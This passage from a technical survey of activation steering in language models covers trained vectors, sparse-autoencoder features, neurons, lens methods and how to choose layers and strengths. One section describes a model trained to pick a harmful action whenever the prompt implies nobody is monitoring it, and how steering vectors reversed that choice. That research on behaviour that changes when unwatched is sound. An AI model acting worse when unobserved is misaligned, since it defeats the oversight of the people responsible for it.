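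Wu, Yu and colleagues crossed three forms with three losses on AxBench concepts. They trained each intervention on 72 pairs of answers and used AxBench's score out of 2:

| Form | Loss | Gemma 2 (average of four sites) | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | BiPO | 0.19 | – | – |
| Fixed vector | Likelihood | 0.65 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| Fixed vector | RePS | 0.72 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
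| LoRA | BiPO | 0.18 | – | – |
| LoRA | Likelihood | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| LoRA | RePS | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| LoReFT | BiPO | 0.08 | – | – |
| LoReFT | Likelihood | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| LoReFT | RePS | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Prompting | – | 0.89 | 1.49 | 1.55 |

On Gemma 2, the training loss affected scores far more than the form of the intervention. Replacing BiPO with RePS raised the fixed vector's score from 0.19 to 0.72, whereas the three forms trained with RePS scored within 0.06 of each other. The difference in means, also a fixed vector, had scored 0.24 in the original AxBench benchmark. Much of the apparent weakness of steering vectors in that benchmark therefore came from how researchers had estimated them.

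The choice among the three forms mattered more on Gemma 3, where the fixed vector was clearly the best. Wu, Yu and colleagues think a more thorough search over training settings might have helped LoRA and LoReFT. LoReFT edits only the prompt's tokens, so its effect may fade over the longer answers allowed for these models, up to 768 tokens instead of 128. On Gemma 2 2B, LoRA and LoReFT trained with RePS beat prompting, averaging 0.80 and 0.78 compared with 0.71, but prompting beat every intervention on the three larger models.

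Researchers can also estimate different parts of one edit in different ways. Wang and colleagues kept the loop direction that GPT-6 Astra had computed from averages and trained only the part that sets how strongly to push each token. This improved on Astra's edit, which suggests that the averaged direction was good enough but the push strengths needed improvement.

### Training on a single example

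A contrast set is sometimes impossible to collect, for instance when a model misbehaves only on rare inputs that nobody has found. Gradient descent can still fit a vector to one prompt and one target answer. The vector can be trained to raise the probability of a desired answer, to lower that of an undesired answer y by minimizing −log(1 − pᵥ(y)), or to do both.

Subramani and colleagues had shown that an optimised vector can make GPT-2 reproduce a particular sentence, but such a vector need not do anything useful for another prompt. Later experiments tested whether single-example vectors generalise. One used a model that had learned to choose a harmful action over a benign one whenever the prompt implied that nobody was monitoring it. Researchers trained each vector at layer 10 on one prompt where the model behaved well. They then counted how often the best vector changed the model's choice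 on other prompts:

| Starting behaviour | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 93.4% | 1.1% |
| Harmful | 15.9% | 83.4% |

Ideally, the first row would be 100 and 0 percent, and the second row 0 and 100 percent. An earlier averaged vector, also built only from prompts where such models behaved well, made them choose harmful actions both when researchers added it and when they subtracted it. The optimised vector controlled the choice in both directions and needed only one training prompt.

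However, those figures are for the best vector, and the results varied with the training prompt. Training at later layers also produced a vector that reversed the model's answer on every prompt. A single training example can't rule this out, because reversing the answer and choosing the harmful action give the same result on it. Testing the vector on a few prompts where the model normally chooses the harmless action, and a few where it normally chooses the harmful one, would expose the mistake.

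Another experiment shows how narrowly a vector can fit its target. If Gemma 2 2B's answer begins with a false statement, such as that Albert Einstein is best known as a musician, the model tends to write "Just kidding!" and correct itself. Single-example vectors and an averaged vector both removed the phrase, but the model still switched to correct facts, now without warning.

The researchers then measured how improbable the steered text was under the base model, given ordinary answers as context. Some optimised vectors produced more probable text than the averaged vector did, so by this measure the narrow training had not made the writing more abnormal. Consistently false text was the least probable. The sudden switch to the truth may therefore have been a normal continuation for the model rather than a failure to find the right vector.

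### Do optimised vectors use the model's own directions?

Hewitt argues that trained vectors steer better than averaged ones, preserve text quality better and cause fewer unintended effects. The strength of the evidence depends heavily on the training loss. Hewitt cites the BiPO and RePS papers together, but in Wu, Yu and colleagues' tests, BiPO's fixed vector scored slightly lower on average than the difference in means had in AxBench. The RePS results support the claim much more strongly. The score used to evaluate RePS includes fluency and relevance to the instruction, so the vector could not have done so well by ruining the text, although the score would miss subtler damage to knowledge or reasoning.

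A trained vector may, however, work by a route that the model never takes by itself, because gradient descent can adjust thousands of numbers in any way that lowers the loss. *Power Steering* warns that in a related method, which needs no labelled examples, optimisation can exploit nonlinearities to find directions away from the manifold of normal activations. Averaging real activations leaves less room for this. On the forum LessWrong, jacob g w reports finding multiple steering vectors that trigger very similar behaviours in one model, so a trained vector that works is not necessarily the direction the model itself uses for the concept.

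But averaged vectors have some of the same problems. Averaging does not pick out a unique direction either, as Braun and colleagues showed with their almost perpendicular vectors, and an averaged vector can also push activations past their normal range. Hewitt sees no reason to call averages more natural, since the mean of many high-dimensional activations is also odd, and asks anyone who relies on the distinction to define it formally. However, Hewitt trained a single direction that steered for four different tasks at four strengths, so it is risky to assume that a trained direction represents a concept just because it steers the model.

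How much this matters depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants to change the output can compare vectors at strengths that produce the same amount of the behaviour, and keep the one that does the least damage on held-out data. On present evidence, that is more likely to be a RePS vector or a well-tuned likelihood vector than a difference in means, though the first two take many training runs.

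Learning how the model represents a concept also requires evidence from unsteered activations. ReFT-r1 builds this into training by taking the steering strength from the model's own activations. The projection step in RePS does something similar, because removing a direction can make the concept less likely only if the activations contained that direction. For any other vector, a simple check is to measure h·v in unsteered activations on new texts with and without the concept. If h·v is no higher when the concept is present, the vector may still control the output, but it is poor evidence of how the model represents the concept.

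## Finding directions without labelled examples

Averages, classifiers and gradient descent all start from examples of a chosen behaviour. Researchers can also get candidate vectors without such examples, from a sparse autoencoder, from the model's own neurons, or by searching for vectors that, when added to an earlier layer, change later layers most. They must then choose among what may be hundreds of thousands of candidates, and much of the disagreement about these methods is about how to make that choice.

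### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a long list of readings z, and a decoder, which turns the readings back into an approximation of h:

z = σ(hW_enc + b_enc)

ĥ = zW_dec + b_dec

Training sets the numbers in W and b. Each reading belongs to one entry in the SAE's dictionary, usually called a feature, and a feature fires when its reading is above zero. In Gemma Scope, the public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, σ sets a reading to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. Each feature's row of W_dec is its decoder vector, d. The approximation is the sum of these vectors, each weighted by its feature's reading, plus a constant. This is the additive formula of the linear representation hypothesis, with the concepts learned in training.

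The loss has two parts:

|h − ĥ|² + λ × (number of features that fire)

Suppose h = (3, 4.2), and the dictionary contains the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Readings of 3 and 4.2 on the first two reproduce h exactly. A reading of 5 on the third alone gives (3, 4), with a squared error of 0.04. If the penalty λ is 0.1 per active feature, the total loss is 0.20 with two features and 0.14 with one, so training favours the single feature. Researchers hope that a feature which often suffices by itself corresponds to one concept.

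Steering uses the decoder vector, which is what the feature contributes to the activation, because the encoder has the same weakness as a linear probe. As *Steering LLMs?* explains, an encoder only has to detect a feature, so its weights may partly reflect whatever helps cancel out other signals.

### Clamping a feature

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) introduced the clamping method that *Steering LLMs?* uses. The researcher fixes one feature's reading at a chosen value c, decodes the edited readings, and adds back the reconstruction error e = h − ĥ. Without this step, the model would lose whatever the SAE failed to capture, even if the researcher changed no readings.

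Because the decoder is linear, everything except the clamped feature cancels:

h′ = h + (c − z_f)d_f

where z_f is the feature's original reading and d_f its decoder vector. In the example above, clamping the third feature from 5 to 10 decodes to (6, 8), and adding back the error of (0, 0.2) gives (6, 8.2). Adding 5 × (0.6, 0.8) to the original activation gives the same answer. Clamping is therefore ordinary vector addition with a strength that varies by token: a token on which the feature already fires strongly gets a smaller push.

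### Features that detect and features that cause

SAE vectors averaged only about 0.16 out of 2 on AxBench, where each feature's label describes the texts on which it fires. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that these texts are the wrong evidence, since they may have little to do with the effect of amplifying the feature.

Arad and colleagues measured the two separately. They first listed tokens for each feature using a lens, a tool that turns activations into something a person can read, usually a distribution over tokens (mischief 2026, *the logit lens zoo*). They used the simplest one, the logit lens, which treats a vector from the middle of the network as if it were the final activation and converts it to token scores. They applied it to each feature's decoder vector and kept the top 20 tokens.

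A feature's input score is the share of the tokens on which it fires most strongly that also appear in this list. To get its output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplified the feature heavily. They then took the highest-ranked token from the list and computed

(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

minus the same quantity without steering. The vocabulary is so large that the first factor is close to 1 for any token near the top, so the score is roughly the probability that the model's next word is one the feature should promote. This takes one forward pass per feature and no examples of the concept.

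Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were typical of the first half of the network, and high output scores were typical of the last third. For example, a feature at layer 8 of Gemma 2 had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. It fired on the word "primary", but amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its token list consisted of forms of "hair", and at a suitable strength it produced "She saw a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess".

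Arad and colleagues then repeated AxBench's steering test on Gemma 2 9B, dropping features with low output scores:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated with no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
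| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the gain as nearly threefold, which is correct relative to AxBench's published scores. Relative to their own unfiltered run, the strictest filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by only 1.2 at layer 31. The rest of the gain arose because their unfiltered run already scored higher than AxBench's published results. They suggest that they drew different instructions or that the judge was unstable, but chance differences between instructions should mostly average out over 500 concepts, so some systematic difference in the set-up may be responsible.

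The comparison with other methods is also uneven, because the filtered average covers only the concepts whose features passed, while the scores for ReFT-r1, LoRA and prompting cover all 500. Those methods might also score higher on just those concepts. The filter does seem to work. In a separate test that counted listed tokens in the generated text, removing low-scoring features roughly doubled the count, while removing the same number at random made no significant difference. However, that test favours features that promote particular words, and a feature for a writing style or a personality trait might steer well without a distinctive list of tokens.

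### Labels from tagged text

In *Steering LLMs?*, published in May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels instead. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which a feature fired, and predicted a tag whenever this share exceeded a threshold. They then matched features to tags by

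score = 2TP / (2TP + w × FP + FN)

where TP is the number of tagged posts the feature caught, FN the number it missed, and FP the number of untagged posts on which it wrongly fired. With w = 1, this is the standard F1 score. Jørgensen and Hansen chose w so that rare and common tags would be comparable, at a setting that punishes false alarms heavily.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", and a feature catches 80 of them. At their setting, w, the weight on each false alarm, is about 10. The score is 0.84 with one false alarm and 0.14 with 99, where ordinary F1 would be 0.57. A feature therefore has to be quite specific to its topic to get the label. They also required at least 50 posts per tag and a minimum output score, and kept the 50 best matches.

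They steered Gemma 2 9B at layers 17 and 32, tried 20 strengths for each feature on 20 instructions, and used cross-validation to choose and test the strength. In several forums, the features scored roughly 0.6, about the same as LoRA had on AxBench. Prompting still scored much higher, and its score also rose, probably because "baseball" is an easier request than AxBench's long automated descriptions. LoRA might also have scored higher on these labels, but the comparison uses its old score.

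The easier labels are only part of the explanation. On the concept grade alone, the gap between SAE steering and prompting mostly closed, but it was wide for randomly chosen features with their public labels. Those random features otherwise scored about the same as AxBench had reported, which makes the higher unfiltered scores in Arad's table harder to explain.

| Study | Source of the labels | Features in the average | SAE score on Gemma 2 9B |
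|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench | Automated descriptions | All 500 per layer | 0.14 to 0.19 |
| Arad and colleagues | Automated descriptions | Those with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.47 to 0.55 |
| *Steering LLMs?* | Users' tags | The best matches in each forum | About 0.6 in several forums |

Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the steering strength for each feature, and AxBench also chose one for each concept, though using only five instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen's better tuning therefore probably matters less than their better labels, although they present strength as another difference and describe AxBench as using one value for all.

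The two rebuttals differ on what makes a good feature. Arad and colleagues conclude that a feature's firing pattern does little to predict how it steers. Yet Jørgensen and Hansen selected mainly on firing patterns, and removing the output score from their procedure made only a modest difference. This may be because they looked for features that fire throughout posts on a topic, whereas the input score is high for features that fire on particular words. The "primary" feature would have a high input score but do badly on Jørgensen and Hansen's measure.

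Both studies show that some SAE features steer well, but they chose which concepts to test based on the features, so they don't show that an SAE will have a good feature for a concept chosen in advance. Trained vectors are the safer choice for such a concept; the RePS vector averaged 0.72 over AxBench's four sites. The best SAE results also depend on labels, since tagged posts are a kind of labelled example, though the labels are used after training and one set serves thousands of features. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering a form of "controlled damage", more useful in research than in a product.

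In tests that measured refusals, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that SAE features whose decoder vectors have close neighbours need less steering strength than isolated ones. A test at a single strength is therefore likely to underrate isolated features. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) ran such a test on 300 random features from each SAE, at a strength of 5. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that steering with several similar features works better than steering with one, which suggests that an SAE can split a concept between features.

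Combining features also has risks. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) steered three features of a Qwen model together. Without steering, words associated with the features appeared in 75 percent of answers to introspective prompts and 2.8 percent of answers to control prompts. At a strength of 500, they appeared in 88.9 percent of answers to both kinds of prompt. At 1,000, every answer was degenerate. At −500, the words disappeared, but the answers collapsed into placeholder text. The labels described when the features fired, but subtracting the features did more than remove the topic.

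### Using a single neuron

A model already contains many fixed vectors that need no further training. Each feed-forward layer has thousands of units called neurons. For each token, a neuron computes a number, multiplies a fixed output vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore treat a neuron as a steering vector that the model applies to itself depending on the context, and test what happens when a researcher applies it instead.

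Researchers had largely given up on neurons because a single one often fires on unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* responds by applying to neurons a distinction that Arad and colleagues drew for SAEs, between the inputs that activate a feature and what the feature adds to the output. For example, one neuron at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention the name. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

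Shone and Dunlap choose a neuron for steering based on the passages on which it fires most strongly, an automated description of it, and the tokens that its output vector promotes according to the Jacobian lens. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search then picks the neurons that match the desired behaviour. The sign also needs checking. For example, the "John" neuron takes negative values when it is in use, so the vector to add is the negative of its output vector.

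Shone and Dunlap report that these vectors steer open-weight models about as well as trained methods do. The same neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If the steering result holds across more models and behaviours, there would be less reason to train an SAE just to get steering vectors.

Other evidence on neurons is mixed. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on each forward pass, which raised its prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. They also found that most neurons have a single main role. But inneratom-ai (*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, 2026) allowed the same 2.9 percent rise in loss in 23 models and found that the largest Gemma 3 needed 21.5 percent of its neurons on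 each token. That is a smaller share than in the smallest Gemma 3, but about twenty times as many neurons. A single neuron is normally a small part of a large sum, so using one to control a large model probably means pushing it far beyond its usual range.

The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" The study started with a push 1.25 times as long as a typical activation and reduced it if the reply was incoherent. In 3.9 percent of replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus. The study had no random-vector control, so it is hard to tell how much of this is due to the neurons.

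### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens ignores the layers between the one being read and the end of the network. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, approximates their effect. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, each giving the change in one output number for a small change in one input number. For a given layer, Anthropic researchers compute the Jacobians at a large number of token positions and average them into one matrix J. Multiplying a neuron's output vector w by J then estimates which tokens the model would become more likely to write, on average, if a little more of w were added at that layer.

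Suppose adding one unit of w raises the logit of "John" by 3 in one text and by 1 in another. The lens averages these slopes and gives 2. If a third text had an erratic slope of −20, the average would fall to about −5 and the reading would be wrong. Noisy positions cause errors like this in practice. A newer version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, fits a separate Jacobian to each group and learns a weight for each, which mostly has the effect of discarding the bad groups.

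The lens can also be inverted to turn words into steering vectors. *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space* (Makwana, 2026) did this with a J-lens for Qwen3-1.7B, using a few tokens related to a concept. The vectors worked well for simple behaviours such as writing in capitals. For complex behaviours that a few words cannot capture, they were brittle and tended to make the model hallucinate. The method takes little effort to try first when certain words are clearly associated with the behaviour.

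### Searching for the largest effect

SAE features and neurons both need some description before anyone can choose between them. MELBO, short for "mechanistically eliciting latent behaviours", needs only a prompt. It looks for a vector of fixed length R at an early source layer that changes the activations at a later target layer as much as possible:

maximise |T(h + v) − T(h)|, with |v| = R

Here T(h) is the target layer's activation when the source layer's activation is h. The researcher uses gradient descent to find the vector v, and repeats the search to find more vectors, each at right angles to those already found. The researcher then reads what the model writes when steered with each one.

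*Power Steering* replaces this with a linear approximation. For a small v, the change at the target layer is about Jv, where J is now the Jacobian from the source layer to the target layer. The unit vectors with the largest effects are its top right singular vectors. J is too large to compute conveniently, but repeated multiplication finds them without it:

v ← JᵀJv, rescaled to length 1

If J triples the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, then JᵀJ multiplies the first by 9 and the second by 1. Starting from (0.71, 0.71), multiplying by JᵀJ and rescaling to length 1 gives (0.99, 0.11). A second step gives (1.00, 0.01), almost exactly the most sensitive direction, (1, 0). In a real model, about 15 forward passes are enough to find the top dozen vectors for one pair of layers, so searching every pair is feasible. The post *an exploration of the j lens* applies the same decomposition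 to the map from a layer to the model's output to find the directions that most affect the logits.

In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand compared MELBO and its linear version with averaged vectors from paired answers. They used Qwen3-14B and seven sets of questions on traits such as corrigibility. Both methods steered more strongly than the averaged vectors and transferred better between question sets. The linear version nearly matched MELBO on logit differences but was slightly worse on generated text.

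The earlier post gives two reasons for caution. For each search method, the author chose one vector out of 12 after seeing their effects on the evaluation prompts, but made no such choice for the averaged vector. At high strengths, the vectors from both searches also often stopped the model from giving a clear answer, which the averaged vector never did.

### What a search without a target can find

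The most interesting result in *Power Steering* concerns an ability that a model had but was not using. Given problems such as "a=5+6, b=2+7, what is a*b?", with earlier examples that stated only the answer, Qwen3-1.7B-Base guessed and was right about 6 percent of the time. The author searched all 378 pairs of layers and found a vector that made the model work through the steps, which raised accuracy to 90 percent. On other tasks, accuracy changed as follows:

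| Task | No steering (%) | With the vector (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar problems | 7.5 | 80.0 |
| Two-digit addition | 0.0 | 71.2 |
| Chained operations | 11.2 | 83.8 |
| Easy word problems | 96.0 | 94.4 |
| Hard word problems | 79.0 | 68.0 |

The model could already do the multiplication itself 97.5 percent of the time, so the vector probably changed how it read and laid out the problem. In the layer's unsteered output, the vector's direction was 3.7 times as prominent as a random one on similar arithmetic prompts, but less prominent than a random one on word problems without mathematics. This is some evidence that the model uses the direction even without steering.

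The author still used correct answers to choose the vector. The search optimised only the size of the effect, and a large effect need not be useful. Some vectors that greatly changed the next-token probabilities produced only a different format, or one odd token followed by a normal answer. On stories, role-play and code, the vectors mostly changed the style. The method worked best where the prompt left the model close to a choice between two behaviours, so the choice of prompt supplies some of the information that labelled examples supply in other methods. The search also leaves the sign of each vector undetermined, and the author tested only one sign when mapping the layers, so may have missed some useful vectors.

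An SAE dictionary may also miss concepts that the model represents, so failing to find a vector is weak evidence that the model lacks a behaviour. Two vectors that are useful separately may not work when combined. Hewitt deliberately trained two vectors that each steered for their own task but whose sum steered for an unrelated third task. Each candidate and each combination needs the same held-out test as a vector fitted on labelled examples, especially after a search over thousands of candidates.

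## Choosing the layer, token positions and strength

A vector that steers well at one layer may do nothing at another, and a strength that works on a single token may ruin the text when applied to every token. Researchers normally find a good combination of layer, token positions and strength by trial and error, then test it on held-out data.

### Sweep, select and test once

Raj's study is a complete example. For sycophancy, there were 900 questions for fitting the vectors, 300 for choosing the settings and 300 for the final test. The procedure had five steps:

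1. Fit a vector at every layer.
2. Steer at each layer in turn with strengths of 1 and −1, and find the layer where the two results differ most.
3. Try that layer and its four neighbours on each side at eight strengths between −2 and 2. Keep the layer with the largest combined gain from its best positive and best negative strength.
4. At that layer, choose the strength that changes the behaviour most while keeping accuracy on three general benchmarks within a fixed budget.
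5. Freeze the layer and strength, and run the held-out test once.

In a model with 32 layers, this requires testing 118 combinations of layer and strength, compared with 256 for a full grid. But because step 3 doesn't use the benchmarks, it can reject a layer that steers slightly less but does much less damage.

Raj tried budgets of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points of accuracy. A setting met the budget only if the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed within it on all three benchmarks. There were 56 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction:

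| Budget (points) | Combinations where any steering met the budget | Of these, passed both held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 9 |
| 3 | 55 | 40 |
| 5 | 56 | 43 |

At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour on held-out questions, so nearly all the failures were on accuracy. Some of these failures may be noise, because a tight budget needs a large benchmark. Suppose steering changes 4 percent of the answers to 1,500 questions, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong. Accuracy stays the same, but the interval for the change in accuracy extends about 1 point below zero, so the setting fails.

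### Which tokens to steer

Steering the prompt's tokens changes how the model processes the request. Attention in later layers uses the altered activations, so the effect carries over into the answer. Steering only the answer's tokens doesn't change how the model processes the request, but applies the steering again at each new token. Steering every token combines these effects, which add up.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, measured how much difference this makes. They added a difference in means at four sets of positions and looked for the lowest strength at which most outputs became incoherent:

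| Tokens steered | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Every token | 3 | 3 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All answer tokens | 50 | 80 |

A strength taken from a paper that steers only the answer tokens could therefore be more than ten times too high for steering every token. The answers in this test were at most 32 tokens long, and the strength limit for answer tokens might be lower in longer texts.

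Steering more tokens doesn't necessarily make the effect more reliable. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) analyses when a steering vector can reproduce the effect that an extra prompt instruction has on attention. A vector added to one token can do this, but adding the same vector to more tokens can introduce further conditions that must be met for the match to hold when the input changes.

Some methods steer only certain tokens. *VERS* (2026) steers reasoning models by adding a vector only at paragraph breaks in their reasoning. In its 1.7-billion-parameter model, steering starts no earlier than the 256th generated token, and the added vector has the same norm as the activation. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* includes a method that takes activations on the wrong side of a classifier's boundary and reflects them across it, so those furthest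 from the boundary move the most. If the boundary is at a reading of 3, a token at 1 moves to 5, one at 2.9 moves to 3.1, and one at 4 is unchanged.

### Why a raw strength means little

An added vector αv of length 40 is 40 percent as long as an activation of length 100, but only 10 percent as long as one of length 400. This ratio matters because each part of a layer first rescales its input to a standard size. If αv is at right angles to the activation, it turns the shorter activation by about 22 degrees and the longer one by about 6.

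*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) shows that activations get longer with depth, and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports that their length also varies considerably between model families. Fitted vectors also vary in length. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) audited 17 models in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* and found that unscaled concept vectors were between 0.12 and 0.27 times as long as the activations in different sizes of Qwen3, with no clear dependence on size.

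The remedy is to express the strength as a fraction of the activation's length:

h′ = h + c‖h‖v

where v has length 1, ‖h‖ is the length of the activation and c is the relative strength. With c = 0.4, the added vector has length 40 for the shorter activation above and 160 for the longer one. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tries c from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for each additive method it compares, so those methods differ only in their vectors.

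Researchers can scale the steering vector to the length of each token's own activation or to the average length for the layer. The choice matters most for the first token of the prompt, whose activation can be far longer than the others in Llama and Qwen models. Scaling to its own length would add a very large vector to that activation, while scaling to the layer's average would barely change its direction.

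Relative strength also seems to track damage to the model. Across Raj's frozen settings, it had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the increase in the model's loss on ordinary text. But layers can differ in sensitivity at the same relative strength, so each layer still needs its own sweep. Shrinking the activation back to its original length after the addition does not help much. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* compared steering with and without this step and concluded that length was not the main factor in keeping the text stable. This may be because the later layers rescale their inputs anyway.

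### Why the effect rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues gave each steered output one of three labels: ordinary, showing the concept, or corrupted. As the steering strength increased, the share showing the concept rose to a peak and then fell, while the corrupted share kept growing. Part of the fall comes from the labels, because a corrupted output could not also count as showing the concept. But Wu, Zhao and Chen found the same rise and fall without such labels, when they compared the probabilities of words for the target concept with those for a rival concept.

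Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, published in February, explain the pattern by separating the model's preference for a concept from its ability to write a valid answer, which they call utility. They take two matched answers to a question, one that shows the concept and one that shows its opposite, with probabilities P⁺ and P⁻:

preference = log(P⁺ / P⁻)

utility = log(U / (1 − U)), where U = P⁺ + P⁻

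If the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1, preference is 1.1 and utility is −0.4. If steering changes them to 0.09 and 0.01, preference doubles to 2.2, but utility falls to −2.2 because the model puts 90 percent of its probability on other answers. This measure of utility is harsh because it counts a good answer in different words as a failure.

Their explanation is that activations for inputs the model handles well lie near a manifold, and that the later layers have learned to work with activations in that region. Steering moves an activation along a straight line. A short move changes the preference and stays close to the region, while a long one leaves it, and the later layers then decode the activation less reliably. Xu and colleagues describe this loss with a validity factor between 0 and 1:

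D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)² / L)^(−p)

Here α₀ is the strength at which the steered activation is back on the manifold, L sets how far it can move before validity drops, and p sets how steeply it drops. Positive and negative strengths have separate values of all three. The two curves are then

preference = (kα + β)D(α) + b

utility = β′D(α) + b′

where k measures how well the vector lines up with the preference, and the other letters are constants. Take α₀ = 0, L = 100, p = 1, k = 1 and β′ = 4, with the remaining constants at zero:

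| Strength | Validity | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.4 |

Going from 5 to 10 gains one unit of preference and costs 1.2 of utility. Beyond 10, both get worse.

Xu and colleagues fitted these curves to Gemma 2 9B at layer 20 and Qwen 2.5 7B at layer 14, using data on psychopathy, power-seeking and ten AxBench concepts. For fixed vectors, R², the share of variation a curve explains, was 0.93 to 0.99 for preference and 0.97 to 0.99 for utility. LoRA and direct weight edits produced similarly shaped curves, so the trade-off is not limited to steering vectors.

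These fits are weaker evidence for the explanation than they look. The preference curve has nine adjustable constants and can take very different shapes. At high strengths it falls back if p is above 0.5, levels off if p is exactly 0.5, and keeps rising if p is lower. In the experiments, preference typically levelled off. Xu and colleagues also refitted the constants to the test examples, which shows that the formula can describe new curves but not that it can predict them. They inferred the loss of validity from the model's outputs instead of measuring how far the activations had moved from their usual region. Fitting a manifold to the activations would be a more direct test.

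The analysis led to a training method, SPLIT. Its loss keeps both matched answers likely and adds a penalty whenever the preference falls below a chosen margin. On the ten AxBench concepts, vectors trained this way scored 1.65 out of 2 on both models, slightly above RePS vectors, which scored 1.56 on Gemma and 1.64 on Qwen.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive a rise and fall without assuming a manifold. In their simplified model, steering changes every token's logit in proportion to α, but at a different rate for each token. Suppose a neutral word has a logit of 4 that steering leaves alone, "happy" starts at 2 and gains 1 per unit of strength, and "ecstatic" starts at −2 and gains 2:

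| Strength | Neutral word | "happy" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 12% | 88% |

As steering strength increases, the probability of "happy" rises and then falls because "ecstatic" overtakes it. At very high strengths, the tokens with the fastest-growing logits take nearly all the probability. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that in a real transformer, the output at these strengths depends only on the steering vector, not the prompt. The concept as a whole can stay likely while the text becomes useless, which reconciles their mostly S-shaped curves for concept probability with the falling curves in other studies.

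They also show that for small strengths the model's loss on ordinary text grows with the square of α. Doubling a small strength therefore roughly doubles the shift in the logits but quadruples the increase in loss. Tests on real language models confirmed that the loss rises as α moves away from zero in either direction and levels off at extreme strengths.

They advise first finding the strength at which the output collapses onto a few tokens or stops depending on the prompt, and ruling out everything above it. The next step is to search the remaining range for the strength that expresses the concept most without lowering output quality past a set limit. In their analysis, each token peaks at a different strength in different contexts, so the chosen strength will be a compromise between inputs.

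### The Linear Accessibility Profile

A sweep over layers is expensive because each layer needs its own steered runs. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, published in April, tries to predict the best layer from unsteered activations. The method uses the logit lens, which reads intermediate activations with the model's own output matrix. For questions with a one-token answer, such as "Paris is the capital of", the main measure is

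A_lin = share of prompts for which the lens ranks the correct token first

Billa also trains a small network to correct each activation before the lens reads it, and calls the resulting accuracy A_mlp. Together with a measure of how sensitive the output is to small random changes at each layer, these make up the Linear Accessibility Profile. It divides layers into three regimes:

| A_mlp | A_lin | Interpretation | Prediction |
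|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The model has not yet represented the answer | No steering method works |
| High | Low | The answer is present, but not in a form the output matrix can read | The difference in means fails; a nonlinear method might work |
| High | High | The answer lines up with the output matrix | The difference in means works |

Billa did not test whether other methods, such as SAE features, succeed where the difference in means fails.

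Billa built families of prompts with two possible answers each, such as "Europe" or "Asia", or "metal" or "wood", and tested the profile on 24 of them. In five models, a family's highest A_lin at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest increase that steering produced in the target answer's probability.

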